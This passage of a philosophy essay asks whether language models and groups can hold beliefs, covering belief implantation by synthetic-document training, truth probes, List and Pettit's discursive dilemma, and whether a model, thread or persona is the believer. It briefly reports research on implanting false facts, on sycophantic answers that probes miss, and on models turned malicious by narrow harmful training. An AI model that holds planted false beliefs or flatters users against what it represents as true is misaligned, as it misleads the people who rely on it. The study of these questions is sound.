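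Prompted and trained models responded differently when the researchers challenged the claims. The researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against them over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, whereas trained ones usually defended it. Giving a trained model more time to reason had hardly any effect. The prompted models resemble the picnic planner who only supposes that it will rain, since they use the claim as a premise but drop it under questioning. The trained models' behaviour is more like belief in this respect, although a sensible believer would yield to good counterarguments.

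*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an intermediate method, which trains a model on documents that assume a claim and states that claim in the prompt accompanying each document. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still gave up the claim when challenged repeatedly. They were trained on only 200 to 500 documents per claim, compared with 10,000 for the comparison models, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference.

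Training did not always produce a stable belief. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. The implanted claim had only some of the effects that a belief about gravity should have. Claims that conflicted less with basic knowledge, such as a false report of a recent event, were much more robust.

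Slocum and colleagues also applied an ordinary truth probe to the models' activations. It mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, both in trained models and in prompted ones, even though the prompted models abandoned the claims easily. So the probe did not distinguish belief from something more like supposition. The researchers then trained a stricter probe to separate the false implanted claims from true statements, using a smaller model implanted with 20 false claims and 20 true ones. This probe picked out most of the false claims, but not the most plausible. Its successes do not show that the model disbelieved those claims, since the invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary text and may have left other traces that the probe could detect.

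### From information to representation

Goldstein and Levinstein argue more generally that language models represent the world. They take five conditions from the main theories of mental representation and argue that models meet each of them.

On informational theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. Successful probes are good evidence that models' internal states carry such information. Fodor also required representations to have causal powers. Interventions like those on Othello-GPT are evidence that models' representations have these powers, and so is research that traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it answered questions by combining separately stored facts. Finally, Fodor required representations to take part in something like ordinary reasoning. As evidence that models meet this requirement,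 Goldstein and Levinstein cite signs that they form a consistent picture of the world. For example, researchers who probed Llama-2 models found that their activations represent where places are and when events happened, in the same way for cities as for landmarks.

Structural theories require the relations between representations to mirror the relations between the things represented, as a map does. GPT-3 had learned only from text, but after seeing a few examples matching names for reddish colours to numerical colour codes, it could also match names for blues. On teleological theories, a representation must get its function from a selection process. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process, because it preserves weights that reduce prediction errors. Training adjusts the weights in a calculated direction, whereas evolution relies on random mutation, but they see no reason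 why this difference should matter.

The evidence for ordinary reasoning is the weakest of the five. Some models that learned a sentence of the form "A is B" could not work out that B is A. Othello-GPT seems to choose its moves partly by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge these results and allow that representation may come in degrees, so that even a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of the conditions to some extent.

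Even if models meet all five conditions, it does not follow that they have beliefs. Othello-GPT has a state that represents a square as black, responds to earlier moves and affects the next one. But the model uses this state only to predict legal moves. Someone who believes the square is black can also tell a friend, plan a trap, or deliberately lose to a child. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat whether models have dispositions to act as a separate question.

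### Whether text is enough

A main objection to the claim that language models represent the world is that a system trained only on text cannot connect its words to anything outside text. Stevan Harnad described the difficulty in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated it in 2020 with a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus has never seen anything on land, but by listening to two people chat, it learns to imitate one of them. Bender and Koller argue that when the other person describes a catapult she has invented, the octopus cannot know what she is talking about.

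Goldstein and Levinstein first reply that text about cats is partly caused by cats, so a causal chain runs from cats to a model's activations. This shows that text does not cut models off from the world, but it is not a complete answer, because the same kind of chain runs from cats to a photocopier copying a book about them. They also reply that a capable system could form hypotheses about what produced the text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite experiments in which a network learned to predict sequences generated by a hidden process. Although the network had seen only the sequences, the arrangement of its activations came to match that of the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the process's hidden states.

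The experiments are good evidence that prediction can lead a network to track things it never observes. They do not explain why its states are about cats in particular, since, as Goldstein and Levinstein accept, many things could share the same structure. The replies are more convincing in combination, because structure narrows down what a state could represent and the causal history of the text helps to select one of the remaining candidates. People who have never been to Antarctica have beliefs about it in a similar way, although, unlike the network, they have seen ice.

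Many current models also process images, and some control robots. This limits the objection to text-only models, and to contents that seem to depend on perception, such as what red looks like. The objection was never decisive for most of the beliefs at issue, because functionalism does not require evidence to arrive through any particular sense. A blind person who reads in an email that the village hall is cold can believe it.

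Goldstein and Levinstein also answer two objections about training. Sceptics, among them Murray Shanahan, argue that a model trained to predict the next word does only that. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the goal of training does not determine how the model achieves it. Evolution favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth partly because doing so helped them reproduce. Others suspect that models only memorise answers. This does happen, but in one experiment a network learning a form of addition first memorised its examples and failed on new ones, then developed a general method and discarded what it had memorised. Othello-GPT also played equally well after openings that had been left out of its training.

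### Dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident that models have the dispositions that beliefs and desires require. The best evidence comes from agents that write software. These agents break a task into steps, edit several files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. We can naturally describe such an agent as believing that a file contains an error and wanting to correct it. But a user sets the agent's goals, and the agent may start each session with no memory of the last. Its behaviour also reflects several stages of training and several sets of instructions, which may not produce one consistent set of desires.

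They think instability may be the most serious threat, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can lead a model to behave quite differently. One response is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

The second response is hard to test from behaviour alone, because an interpreter could explain any inconsistent reply as a lie. Evidence from activations would help if it showed the model representing one answer as true while giving another. But the truth probes did badly here, since Ying and colleagues' factual probes could not recognise sycophantic answers. So Goldstein and Levinstein seem right, for now, that the question remains open.

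### How much of the role the evidence covers

For simple and well-known facts, the models in these studies have representations that meet the accuracy condition. They partly meet the coherence condition, since the readings stay coherent under "not" and "and" in the middle layers but not when the model has to count or calculate in several steps. The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Some directions work across many subjects, but they may mark what is acceptable in a context rather than what the model believes. The use condition is well supported for board positions and for grammatical features such as singular and plural. For truth directions, the effects are small, and the general direction did not help at all.

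These results come mainly from models with 70 billion weights or fewer, while the best behavioural evidence concerns more capable models such as GPT-5.6 Terra. Combining evidence of a belief-like state in one model with evidence of consistent behaviour in another does not make a case that either model has beliefs. Few studies have tested whether a representation stays stable over time, as a standing belief does. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether that stability should be a further condition.

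The largest gap in the evidence concerns whether a single representation influences the range of behaviour that a belief should. Further training can change how a model writes oven software, explains bakery safety and estimates a budget, but it alters a great many weights at once, so it doesn't show whether one inner state is responsible for all three changes. A more direct test would take the model that learned to bake cakes at 450°F and shift only its activation for that claim from true towards false. If the software, the safety rules and the budget all changed to fit 350°F, that inner state would play much of the role that functionalists assign to a belief.

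## How a group can hold a view its members reject

A committee is easier to inspect than a language model because anyone with permission can read its minutes, interview its members and watch them vote. But the members have beliefs of their own, so what people call the committee's belief may just be the members' beliefs.

### Adding up the members' beliefs

On a summative account, a group's belief consists in the beliefs of its members. Anthony Quinton, who introduced the term in the 1970s, held that ascribing a mental state to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. On this account, if most people in a village believe the hall is cold, the village believes it.

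It is harder to say how many members must share the belief. In *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*, Broncano-Berrocal gives the example of the Brexit referendum, in which 52% voted to leave the European Union. People might reasonably disagree about whether that is enough to say that the British believed they should leave. Some members' opinions may also count more than others'. He imagines a ten-member group whose rules give an expert's opinion five points and anyone else's one point. Two experts believe that p, and eight non-experts believe that p is false. The experts win by ten points to eight, so the group's opinion is that p, although most of its members reject it.

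A summative account can accommodate this case by weighting the members' beliefs, but it cannot allow a group belief that no member shares. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert uses the term correlativism for this restriction, which says that if a group believes that p, at least one member believes that p. Non-summative accounts drop the restriction.

Even when every member holds a belief, the group may not. Gilbert imagines a tribe whose members all believe that the north is the region of destruction, but each hides this for fear that the others would mock him. She thinks this casts doubt on the claim that the tribe believes it. Broncano-Berrocal replies with a board of directors who all secretly find the chief executive obnoxious but treat him as a nice man. Here it seems more natural to say that the board finds him obnoxious, and Broncano-Berrocal concludes that intuitions about cases cannot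 settle the matter alone. A functionalist can instead ask what the shared opinion does. As long as every director keeps it out of the board's business, it does not affect whom the board promotes or what the board tells shareholders, so it does not play the role of a belief of the board.

### Joint commitment

On Gilbert's own non-summative account, a group believes that p when its members are jointly committed to believing that p as a body. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness to let p stand as the group's view. Suppose the chair of the village hall committee says "So we think the hall is cold", and the other two nod. Each then owes it to the others to speak and act, on committee business, as part of a single body that believes the hall is cold. If the treasurer tells a heating engineer that the hall is warm enough, without saying that this is her personal opinion,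 the others are entitled to rebuke her. She could cancel a private resolution to eat less sugar by herself, but she can cancel the joint commitment only if the others agree.

None of the three has to privately believe the hall is cold. They might all find it warm but have settled on "cold" to please someone who regularly hires the hall.

Joint commitment explains how a group's view can guide what its members do, but explains much less about how evidence affects that view. Members can commit to a view without evidence and keep the commitment after the evidence changes. If a company's directors agree to stand by the claim that its product is safe, knowing that it isn't, Gilbert's account seems to imply that the company believes the claim, though most people would say it is lying. Some critics therefore argue that joint commitment produces only acceptance, which is treating a proposition as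 true for some purpose. To find something closer to belief, we have to look at how groups form and revise their views.

### Three premises and a conclusion

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a company whose employees own it. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making if and only if three things are true: the danger is serious (p), the guard would be effective (q), and the employees can bear the loss of pay (r). Suppose there are three employees, with these opinions:

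| | p: serious danger | q: effective guard | r: bearable loss | Worth the sacrifice (p and q and r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ben | no | yes | yes | no |
| Carla | yes | yes | no | no |
| Vote | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 0–3 |

No employee has made a mistake in reasoning, because anyone who rejects one premise should reject the conclusion. Yet a majority accepts each of the three premises, and a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

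The group can accept a conclusion that all three employees reject because a different employee votes against each of the three premises, while the other two accept it. Two premises would not be enough, because any two majorities in the same group share at least one member, who would accept both premises and therefore the conclusion. Scholars had earlier discussed a legal example with two premises, in which three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. Each point passes by two votes to one, but only one judge accepts both and thinks him liable.

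The employees could vote only on the premises and infer the conclusion, but they would then give up the pay rise that all three wanted to keep. Or they could vote only on the conclusion and keep the rise. The company's views would then be consistent but incomplete. It ought to reject at least one premise, but the vote doesn't settle which, so there would be no answer if a safety inspector asked whether the company considers the danger serious. Moen points out in *Redundant Group Agency* that such a group lacks beliefs we would expect an agent to have.

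### The impossibility theorem

Other voting rules run into the same trouble. List and Pettit considered every possible procedure that takes the members' yes-or-no judgments and produces judgments for the group. They assumed at least two members, and an agenda containing at least two separate propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction. They then placed three conditions on the procedure:

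- **Universal domain:** it works for every combination of opinions that rational members could have.
- **Anonymity:** it matters how many members hold an opinion, but not which ones.
- **Systematicity:** it treats all propositions alike, so if the same people support two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

The group's judgments should also be complete, consistent and deductively closed. That is, the group should accept either each proposition on the agenda or its negation, but never both, and it should accept any agenda proposition that follows from others it has accepted. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee all this.

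A case with three members shows why. Suppose Ann accepts both P and Q, Ben accepts only P, and Carla accepts only Q. Ben and Carla also accept that P and Q are not both true, so each of these three propositions has two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat propositions with equal support alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it has rejected the negation of "P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But P follows from "P and Q", and the group has rejected P. The problem arises however many votes a proposition needs to pass.

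Groups therefore have to give something up, and they can give up completeness by requiring a large majority. If a group has k propositions to decide, its views will be consistent if it accepts only those that get more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any one accepted proposition, so those who reject at least one make up less than k × 1/k of the group, which is less than the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts every proposition the group accepts, and since that member's opinions are consistent, the group's are too. The employees have four propositions to decide, so they would need more than three quarters of the votes, which among three people means unanimity. They would agree to keep their pay and have no collective view about the danger, the guard or the loss.

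A group can also give up anonymity and let one director decide. Or it can give up universal domain and hope that its members' opinions line up from left to right, so that on every question all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of members, the majority's judgments are then those of the person in the middle. In both cases the group's views are also some member's views. If the group instead gives up systematicity, it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from the results. Only this solution can leave the group with a conclusion that none of its members believes.

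This solution requires agreement about which propositions are the premises. An employee who is certain that nobody should lose pay might treat that as a premise and infer that the guard must be less useful than it seems. List and Pettit acknowledge that there is no independent criterion for what counts as a premise. The company's beliefs, if it has any, depend partly on the order in which it considers the questions.

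### Whether the verdict works as a belief

Suppose the employees vote on the premises, and their minutes record that the sacrifice is worth making. For a functionalist, whether the company believes this depends on what happens next. If the payroll clerk withholds the pay rise and someone orders the guard, the verdict and the company's aim of protecting its staff are together guiding its actions. The recorded premises can affect other decisions too. Having concluded that the danger is serious, the company might also insure against accidents.

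The group's verdict can also change in response to evidence. If an engineer shows that the guard doesn't work, Ben and Carla will change their votes on q to no, which was already Ann's vote, and the company will have to drop the conclusion. The company will then have revised its view for a good reason, even though no employee has changed their mind about the conclusion, since none of them accepted it.

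Many groups have to correct inconsistencies that arise over longer periods. In an example from List and Pettit, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to reduce other spending. If the members ignore their earlier votes, the party may end up committed to policies it cannot afford together. If they notice the conflict and either cut spending or reopen an earlier decision, the party's recorded views constrain one another much as a person's beliefs do.

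A difference between a group's view and its members' views is not enough for any of this. In a case that List and Pettit discuss in their 2011 book, every member believes that p, but expects all the others to vote against it and would rather not stand out, so everyone votes against it. The group has adopted a view that all its members reject, but the vote reflects what the members expect of each other and was not influenced by evidence about p.

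In the same book, List and Pettit count something as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to combine them to act on its surroundings (as reported in Rupert 2019, *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*). They also apply three standards of rationality, which Moen describes as relating an agent's attitudes to facts, to other attitudes and to actions. The employees' company can meet all three standards to a fair degree with some voting rules, a set of minutes and a few conscientious staff.

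Bryce Huebner's account, set out in a 2013 book, is more demanding. He looks for specialised parts that exchange information and together produce skilful, goal-directed behaviour that is sensitive to what matters to the group as such. He would not ascribe a mind to an organisation that merely carries out the plans of a few powerful people, or to a crowd whose movements result from each person following simple rules. A better candidate is the navigation team on a large ship, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described in a 1995 book. Some sailors take bearings on landmarks and report them by telephone, another records them, and another plots the ship's position on a chart. The plotted position depends on several sailors' observations and guides the steering, and the next round of bearings corrects it.

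Huebner thinks that groups can have minds of many grades, some closer to those of honeybees or cats than to ours. He thinks groups are unlikely to be believers in the fullest sense. Three employees voting in one room would do poorly by his standards because the group has almost no specialised parts. List and Pettit's theory concerns the logical relations among a group's judgments, while Huebner's concerns the mechanisms that produce them. The functional role of belief requires some of both, because the judgments in the minutes could be perfectly consistent and still have little connection with what happens in the workshop.

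### Whether the members explain everything

List and Pettit also argue that we need to treat some groups as agents to explain what those groups do. As Moen summarises the reasoning, when few or no members hold the group's judgments, those judgments must belong to the group itself. Philosophers call this position non-redundant realism because it implies that talk of group agents explains things that talk of members cannot.

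But the employees have other relevant attitudes besides their opinions about the sacrifice. Each is willing to follow the agreed procedure and let its result stand as the company's view. This willingness is weaker than believing the result, but together with the votes on p, q and r it explains why the company gives up the pay rise. Rupert makes a similar point about an appeal court that upholds a conviction although none of the judges believes the accused is guilty. One judge may respect precedent and another may fear a riot. Rupert argues that once an explanation includes these reasons, a further belief belonging to the court adds nothing. The example is slightly awkward, because appeal courts often ask only whether the trial was sound, and a judge can uphold a conviction without expressing any view about guilt, but Rupert's general point doesn't depend on it. List and Pettit also claimed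 that the relation between group and individual decisions is too complex for outsiders to deal with the group through its members. Rupert answers that a lobbyist can work out exactly whom to approach from the procedures List and Pettit describe. If a separate team of experts decides each premise, for example, she should talk to the team she has the best chance of winning over.

List and Pettit compare a group's relation to its members with a person's relation to their brain. We still ascribe beliefs to people even though neurons produce their behaviour. Rupert objects that neurons and beliefs are different kinds of thing, whereas group and individual beliefs are supposed to be the same kind. For him, the question is therefore how many beliefs to posit, and an explanation that needs fewer is better.

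For a functionalist, Rupert's argument rules out too much. The body of Block's space colonist consists of tiny crews flying tiny ships, and the crews' beliefs and intentions explain every movement of her particles. By Rupert's reasoning, we should not attribute any beliefs to her. If Block is right that she can still think, beliefs in the parts do not exclude beliefs in the whole. The functionalist also adds nothing extra to the company, because on her view the employees, their procedure and their minutes together realise the role. Similarly, a brick's weight and roughness explain how it holds a door open, and the brick is still a doorstop. Facts about the members may well explain everything the company does. That is a problem for the claim that group agents are indispensable to explanation, but premise 3 of the argument for non-human believers requires only that something in the company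 plays the role.

### Strategic voting

Moen raises a different difficulty, which does threaten premise 3. Members often care more about a conclusion than about its premises, so when the group votes on premises, they have a reason to misreport what they think. In the employees' case, Ann believes that the danger is serious but opposes the sacrifice because she thinks the guard is useless. She can see that q will pass. If she votes against p despite believing it, p fails by two votes to one and she keeps her pay rise. The company then denies that the danger is serious, although two of its three members believe that it is.

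In Moen's main example, every member of a party believes that greenhouse gases cause global warming. The two thirds who oppose climate policies vote against this claim because of that opposition, so the party denies something that every member believes. They could have achieved their aim honestly, since they had enough votes to reject the other premise, that warming would justify such policies. Moen answers that a false vote may still be worthwhile in case other members change their minds or are lying. Ann's vote is a clearer case because it changes the result.

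Moen argues that such a group fails the standard relating attitudes to facts. An observer who expects it to believe what the evidence supports will predict its behaviour badly, and would predict it better by studying the members. Since List and Pettit are interpretivists, he concludes that they should not ascribe agency to such groups.

List and Pettit saw the problem and looked for procedures that give members no reason to lie. A procedure does this if it decides each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone, and if extra support can never turn acceptance into rejection. But when the propositions are logically connected, it is hard to meet these conditions and keep the group consistent. List and Pettit also suggest changing what members care about, for example by building a culture in which people gain esteem for honest answers. Moen replies that this makes group agency an ideal,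 while the theory was supposed to apply to real groups. Voting on the conclusion removes Ann's reason to lie, but it leaves the company with no definite views on p, q and r. So the procedure that gives a group the most belief-like set of views is also the one its members have most reason to manipulate.

The manipulated company may still have beliefs. If it removes the warning signs around the machine because its records list the danger as not serious, that false view is guiding its behaviour. People form false beliefs for self-serving reasons too. Moen argues that Linda, who disregards the evidence about global warming because she doesn't want to consume less, is a different case because she has no smaller agents inside her with strategies of their own. But an interpretivist is supposed to ignore what goes on inside a system, and from outside, Linda and the party look much alike, since an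 observer can explain the denial in both cases as wishful thinking.

A functionalist who does consider a group's internal workings should be more worried. If the company's recorded view of the danger depended only on the employees' bargaining over pay, and not on the state of the machine, it would not be a belief about the danger. Whether a real group is in this position depends on how often its members vote dishonestly. Moen shows that rational members could do so, but he does not measure how often they do. He accepts that treating groups as agents sometimes works, but claims that it is less reliable than treating people as agents.

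Moen suggests testing whether a group tracks the facts by comparing its view with the unanimous view of its competent members, but this test needs care. Suppose a water company lets its chemists decide whether there is lead in the supply, and its doctors decide whether that much lead would harm children. The chemists find lead but doubt that it would do harm. The doctors are sure it would do harm but doubt that the lead is there. Everyone therefore thinks the children are safe, but the company relies on each team for its own subject and concludes that they are in danger. Moen uses a case with this structure to show that a group's view can be baffling to an outside interpreter. But each step in the company's reasoning comes from the people who know most about it, while every member's own opinion relies partly on a guess about the other team's subject, so the group may be better than any of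 its members at tracking the truth in this case.

### Whether groups and individuals share a kind of cognition

Rupert's other objection is that group belief and human belief are too different to be a single scientific kind. On a functionalist view, a human belief has a place in a large network that also includes perception, fear, memory, dreaming and hope. A theory of how companies behave contains nothing like this network. Economists can describe a firm and a household budget with the same equations, but Rupert thinks this matches only two small fragments. He accepts that group states may be scientifically interesting, and denies only that anyone has shown them to be the same kind of state as human beliefs.

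He proposes a test for whether different systems are of the same kind. Physicists start with a simple equation for an idealised pendulum, then add terms for friction and an outside push. The resulting family of models fits many physical systems, which is good evidence that they are all harmonic oscillators. If researchers could adapt successful models of human cognition to groups in the same way, that would be good evidence that groups have cognition too.

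Rupert sketches where they might begin. In humans, many mechanisms work together in overlapping combinations. Someone walking around furniture uses one mechanism that detects edges, another that works out shapes from shading, and others that control her legs, and each of these also helps with different tasks. He treats this integration as necessary for cognition and thinks some groups may have it. But many biological or chemical systems may have it too, so cognition requires something more, which he suspects typical groups would lack. A supreme court issues rulings and a basketball team plays basketball, but neither does much else as a group. Individual people are usually more flexible than the groups they belong to. Rupert considers the prospects for group cognition dim, though he leaves the question to further research.

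His examples are rather favourable to his case. A large manufacturer designs aircraft, trains apprentices, fights lawsuits and negotiates with governments, and it can move people and money between these tasks. No employee could do all of that, but each can do many things that the firm cannot. The comparison therefore depends on which abilities we count.

The functionalist's main reply is that the role of belief may be much less detailed than human psychology as a whole. Common-sense functionalists never claimed that everything with beliefs must also dream. But if the role is less detailed, psychologists' discoveries about human belief may not carry over to companies, a problem Kim's example of jade illustrates. A psychofunctionalist who takes the role from human psychology should agree with Rupert and will count few groups, if any, as believers.

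### Group agents and AI systems

In 2021 List drew a parallel between group agents and AI systems, since both are artificial systems that can pursue goals and affect the social world. He suggested that a group agent is in effect an AI system that runs on people instead of computer chips. List does not think that groups are phenomenally conscious, and he was mainly interested in responsibility and rights. He argued that because the law already holds companies responsible for some of what they do, it might under certain conditions treat AI systems similarly. Attributing beliefs to a particular group or AI system still requires evidence about that system.

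Companies and neural networks also differ in ways that affect this evidence. A company's parts are people with beliefs and interests, so they can manipulate its views as Moen describes, by voting dishonestly to protect their pay. A neural network's weights can't do this, though training can distort a model's answers in other ways, for instance by rewarding it for agreeing with users. That distortion doesn't require any part of the model to pursue its own aim.

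A company also gets much of its understanding from its members. When the minutes describe a guard as effective, the people who read them know what a guard is and have probably seen one. No one inside a language model understands its activations, so what connects them to the world has to be explained at the level of the model itself. For the same reason, a company's records are much easier to interpret than a probe's results.

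In 2019 Rupert compared groups with specialised AI systems such as Deep Blue, which could only play chess. He thought that neither had the flexibility that real intelligence requires. The comparison doesn't hold for today's general-purpose language models. The models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, for instance, worked across medicine, a game and social science. A supreme court still does little besides deciding cases. If a believer must be able to use its information for many different purposes, some language models are now better candidates for belief than many of the groups that philosophers usually discuss.

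## Which entity would hold the belief

Someone who says a chatbot believes something may mean the trained model, the computers running it, or a particular conversation with it. The third premise of the argument for non-human believers is about "this system", so its truth can depend on which of these the system is. A state plays the role of a belief only if it affects the right other states, and states in one conversation do not ordinarily affect states in another. Groups raise a similar problem, because two committees can have exactly the same members, and those members have their own beliefs.

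### Two conversations about a boiler

Suppose Ann and Ben each ask the same language model whether the village hall can open on Saturday. Ann pastes in an engineer's report that the boiler has passed its inspection, and the model drafts an invitation. Ben pastes in another engineer's report that there is a gas leak, and the model drafts a notice closing the hall. If they ask about the boiler, the model tells Ann it is safe and Ben it is dangerous.

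The trained model is a poor candidate for either belief. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so neither report has affected them. If we attribute both conclusions to the model anyway, we can't predict its next reply without knowing which conversation it belongs to. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also rejects the model as the thing we talk to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report his reasons: a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it stays the same during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much across contexts for it to have one coherent character.

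Goldstein and Lederman reach a similar conclusion using an interpretivist test. They look for entities whose behaviour we can predict well from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing things more finely than necessary. The model as a whole fails this test, so they attribute beliefs and desires to instances. On their account, an instance generally wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals the prompt specifies. Ann's instance and Ben's have the same general desires but different beliefs about the boiler.

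The weights still matter, because they store information that both instances use, such as the fact that gas leaks are dangerous. A functionalist can say that each instance believes this and that the same weights help to realise the belief in both. Two people might similarly rely on one reference book, although they would have to look the information up.

Hardware is no better a candidate than the trained model. One chip can process many conversations at once, so Ann's and Ben's may both run on it. A conversation can also move between servers, with one reply coming from New York and the next from Texas. If the hardware were the believer, Ann might be talking to a different believer after every message.

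### The conversation as the believer

Chalmers thinks the thing we talk to should be a unified system that processes our messages, produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, and has coherent apparent beliefs and desires. He concludes that it is a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains his comparison of this entity to an online shopping cart. Machines in several countries may run the cart, but it is still real because customers can put things in it and find them there later.

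Chalmers calls this entity a thread. A thread is a series of stretches of processing, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before, according to the definition quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which an operation separates office workers' memories of work from their memories of home. One chip can run both Ann's thread and Ben's, just as one worker's body has both sets of memories. Chalmers attributes only quasi-beliefs to threads, but a philosopher who thinks that threads really believe things could draw the boundary in the same place.

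Jonathan Birch thinks nothing with a mind lasts through a conversation with an AI system. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, which is much less than the memories and intentions that connect a person's past and present. He calls the impression of a lasting conversational partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model's steps are connected by more than the transcript. As the model processes each token, its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, store two lists of numbers. One list, the key, indicates what kind of information is available, and the other, the value, contains the information. At a later token, the model compares a third list, the query, with the stored keys and brings in the values that match best. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B has

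8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

such connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

The content of the connections matters more than their number, because the number does not show that they carry anything like beliefs. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it wrote the first word, its activations represented the word "rabbit", which was not yet in the transcript. This representation then guided the line it wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

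Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights together are enough to reconstruct these states. Providers do reconstruct them, because running the whole transcript through the model again is usually more efficient than transferring the stored keys and values when a conversation moves to another server. Beckmann and Butlin accept that we could describe this either as one instance whose states the new server rebuilds or as a series of instances. What matters to a functionalist is that the stored or rebuilt states affect later replies. If Ann asks whether to order food for Saturday, the conclusion about the boiler can still influence the answer.

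Switching to a different model is a harder case. The new model cannot use the old keys and values, so it has to process the transcript with its own weights. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the new model might have no plan to write "rabbit" and might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin, who call a single model's processing of one conversation a virtual instance, therefore think the conversation would contain two minds in succession, whereas Chalmers's thread continues through the switch.

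Multiple realisability weakens part of their argument. If the new model also concludes from the engineer's report that the boiler is safe, it has the same type of belief as before, even though different numbers realise it. The loss of unfinished plans is a better reason to recognise a new believer. But we don't need to settle this disagreement to ask whether something in Ann's conversation now believes that the boiler is safe, because on both views, any such belief would be in the same current processing.

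Congdon considers a more extreme case in which two models write a reply together, alternating after every token. He expects the reply would still be coherent, though he has not tried it, and he suggests that threads last at most one token. A believer that brief could hardly draw a conclusion and later act on it. If the joint reply were coherent, a functionalist would have more reason to treat the two models and the growing text together as the system that might have beliefs.

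### Personas

A chatbot's character can also change during a conversation while the model stays the same. Chalmers has received many emails from people who believe that a new AI entity has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. They often name the entity, and his example is "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant is the clearest example, because developers train models to behave that way.

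There is some evidence that personas correspond to something inside models. Lu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 275 characters, such as a librarian and a ghost, and recorded their activations. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant. The researchers then gradually led a model to claim to be conscious in conversation, and its activations drifted away from the assistant end of this scale. When they kept the activations near that end, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

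Beckmann and Butlin use this evidence to propose two further candidates. On the instance-persona view, each mind is a part of one conversation in which a single persona is active, so Ann would be talking to a new mind if the assistant became Aura. On the model-persona view, each mind consists of the mechanisms that produce a persona wherever the model is running. On this view, a user who lost her conversation with Aura and later got the same model to produce Aura again would be talking to the same mind.

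The table applies the six views to Ann and Ben, assuming that both are talking to the helpful assistant.

| Proposed believer | Beliefs about the boiler | What would bring in a different believer during Ann's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | One believer with contradictory beliefs, if it has either belief | A switch to another model |
| Hardware | One believer or several, depending on where the conversations run | A move to another machine |
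| Virtual instance | Two believers with one belief each | A switch to another model |
| Thread | Two believers with one belief each | Nothing, as long as the conversation so far is passed on |
| Persona within an instance | Two believers with one belief each | A change of persona or model |
| Persona across instances | One believer with contradictory beliefs | A change of persona or model |

Beckmann and Butlin consider a similar case, in which users tell two Aura instances inconsistent things. They argue that such a mind would have many separate branches, and contradictory beliefs in different branches are no stranger than a person's having different beliefs at different times. The comparison does not quite fit, because a person who changes her mind gives up the old belief and can usually remember why. Ann's and Ben's instances hold their beliefs at the same time, and neither can use what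 the other has learned. Since a belief's role includes combining with the believer's other beliefs, a functionalist has good reason to say that there are two believers.

Dividing Ann's conversation when the persona changes is not clearly better. The new persona can still use the keys and values stored under the old one, including what the model concluded about the boiler. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. He kept his memories, and most people think he was the same person. If the conclusion about the boiler still guides Aura's advice about Saturday, it seems unnecessary to say that one believer has passed it to another.

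Personas matter more if they change what a model represents as true. Research by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) suggests that they can. But Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that models playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin largely kept their usual representations of truth, as an actor can play Darwin without adopting his beliefs. These representations changed much more in models that had become malicious on unrelated subjects after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Truth probes are often unreliable, so this is tentative evidence that such training changes a model's beliefs and that ordinary role-play doesn't.

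Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona lasts from one reply to the next. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura and changed the keys and values stored during its earlier replies, but not the text. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original stored states and a "language model" every time with the changed ones. So the stored states affected the character of later replies. In another test, the persona did not seem to be active while the model was processing the user's messages. The persona could still have beliefs during that time, since people also keep beliefs that they are not thinking about.

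### When copies of one model differ

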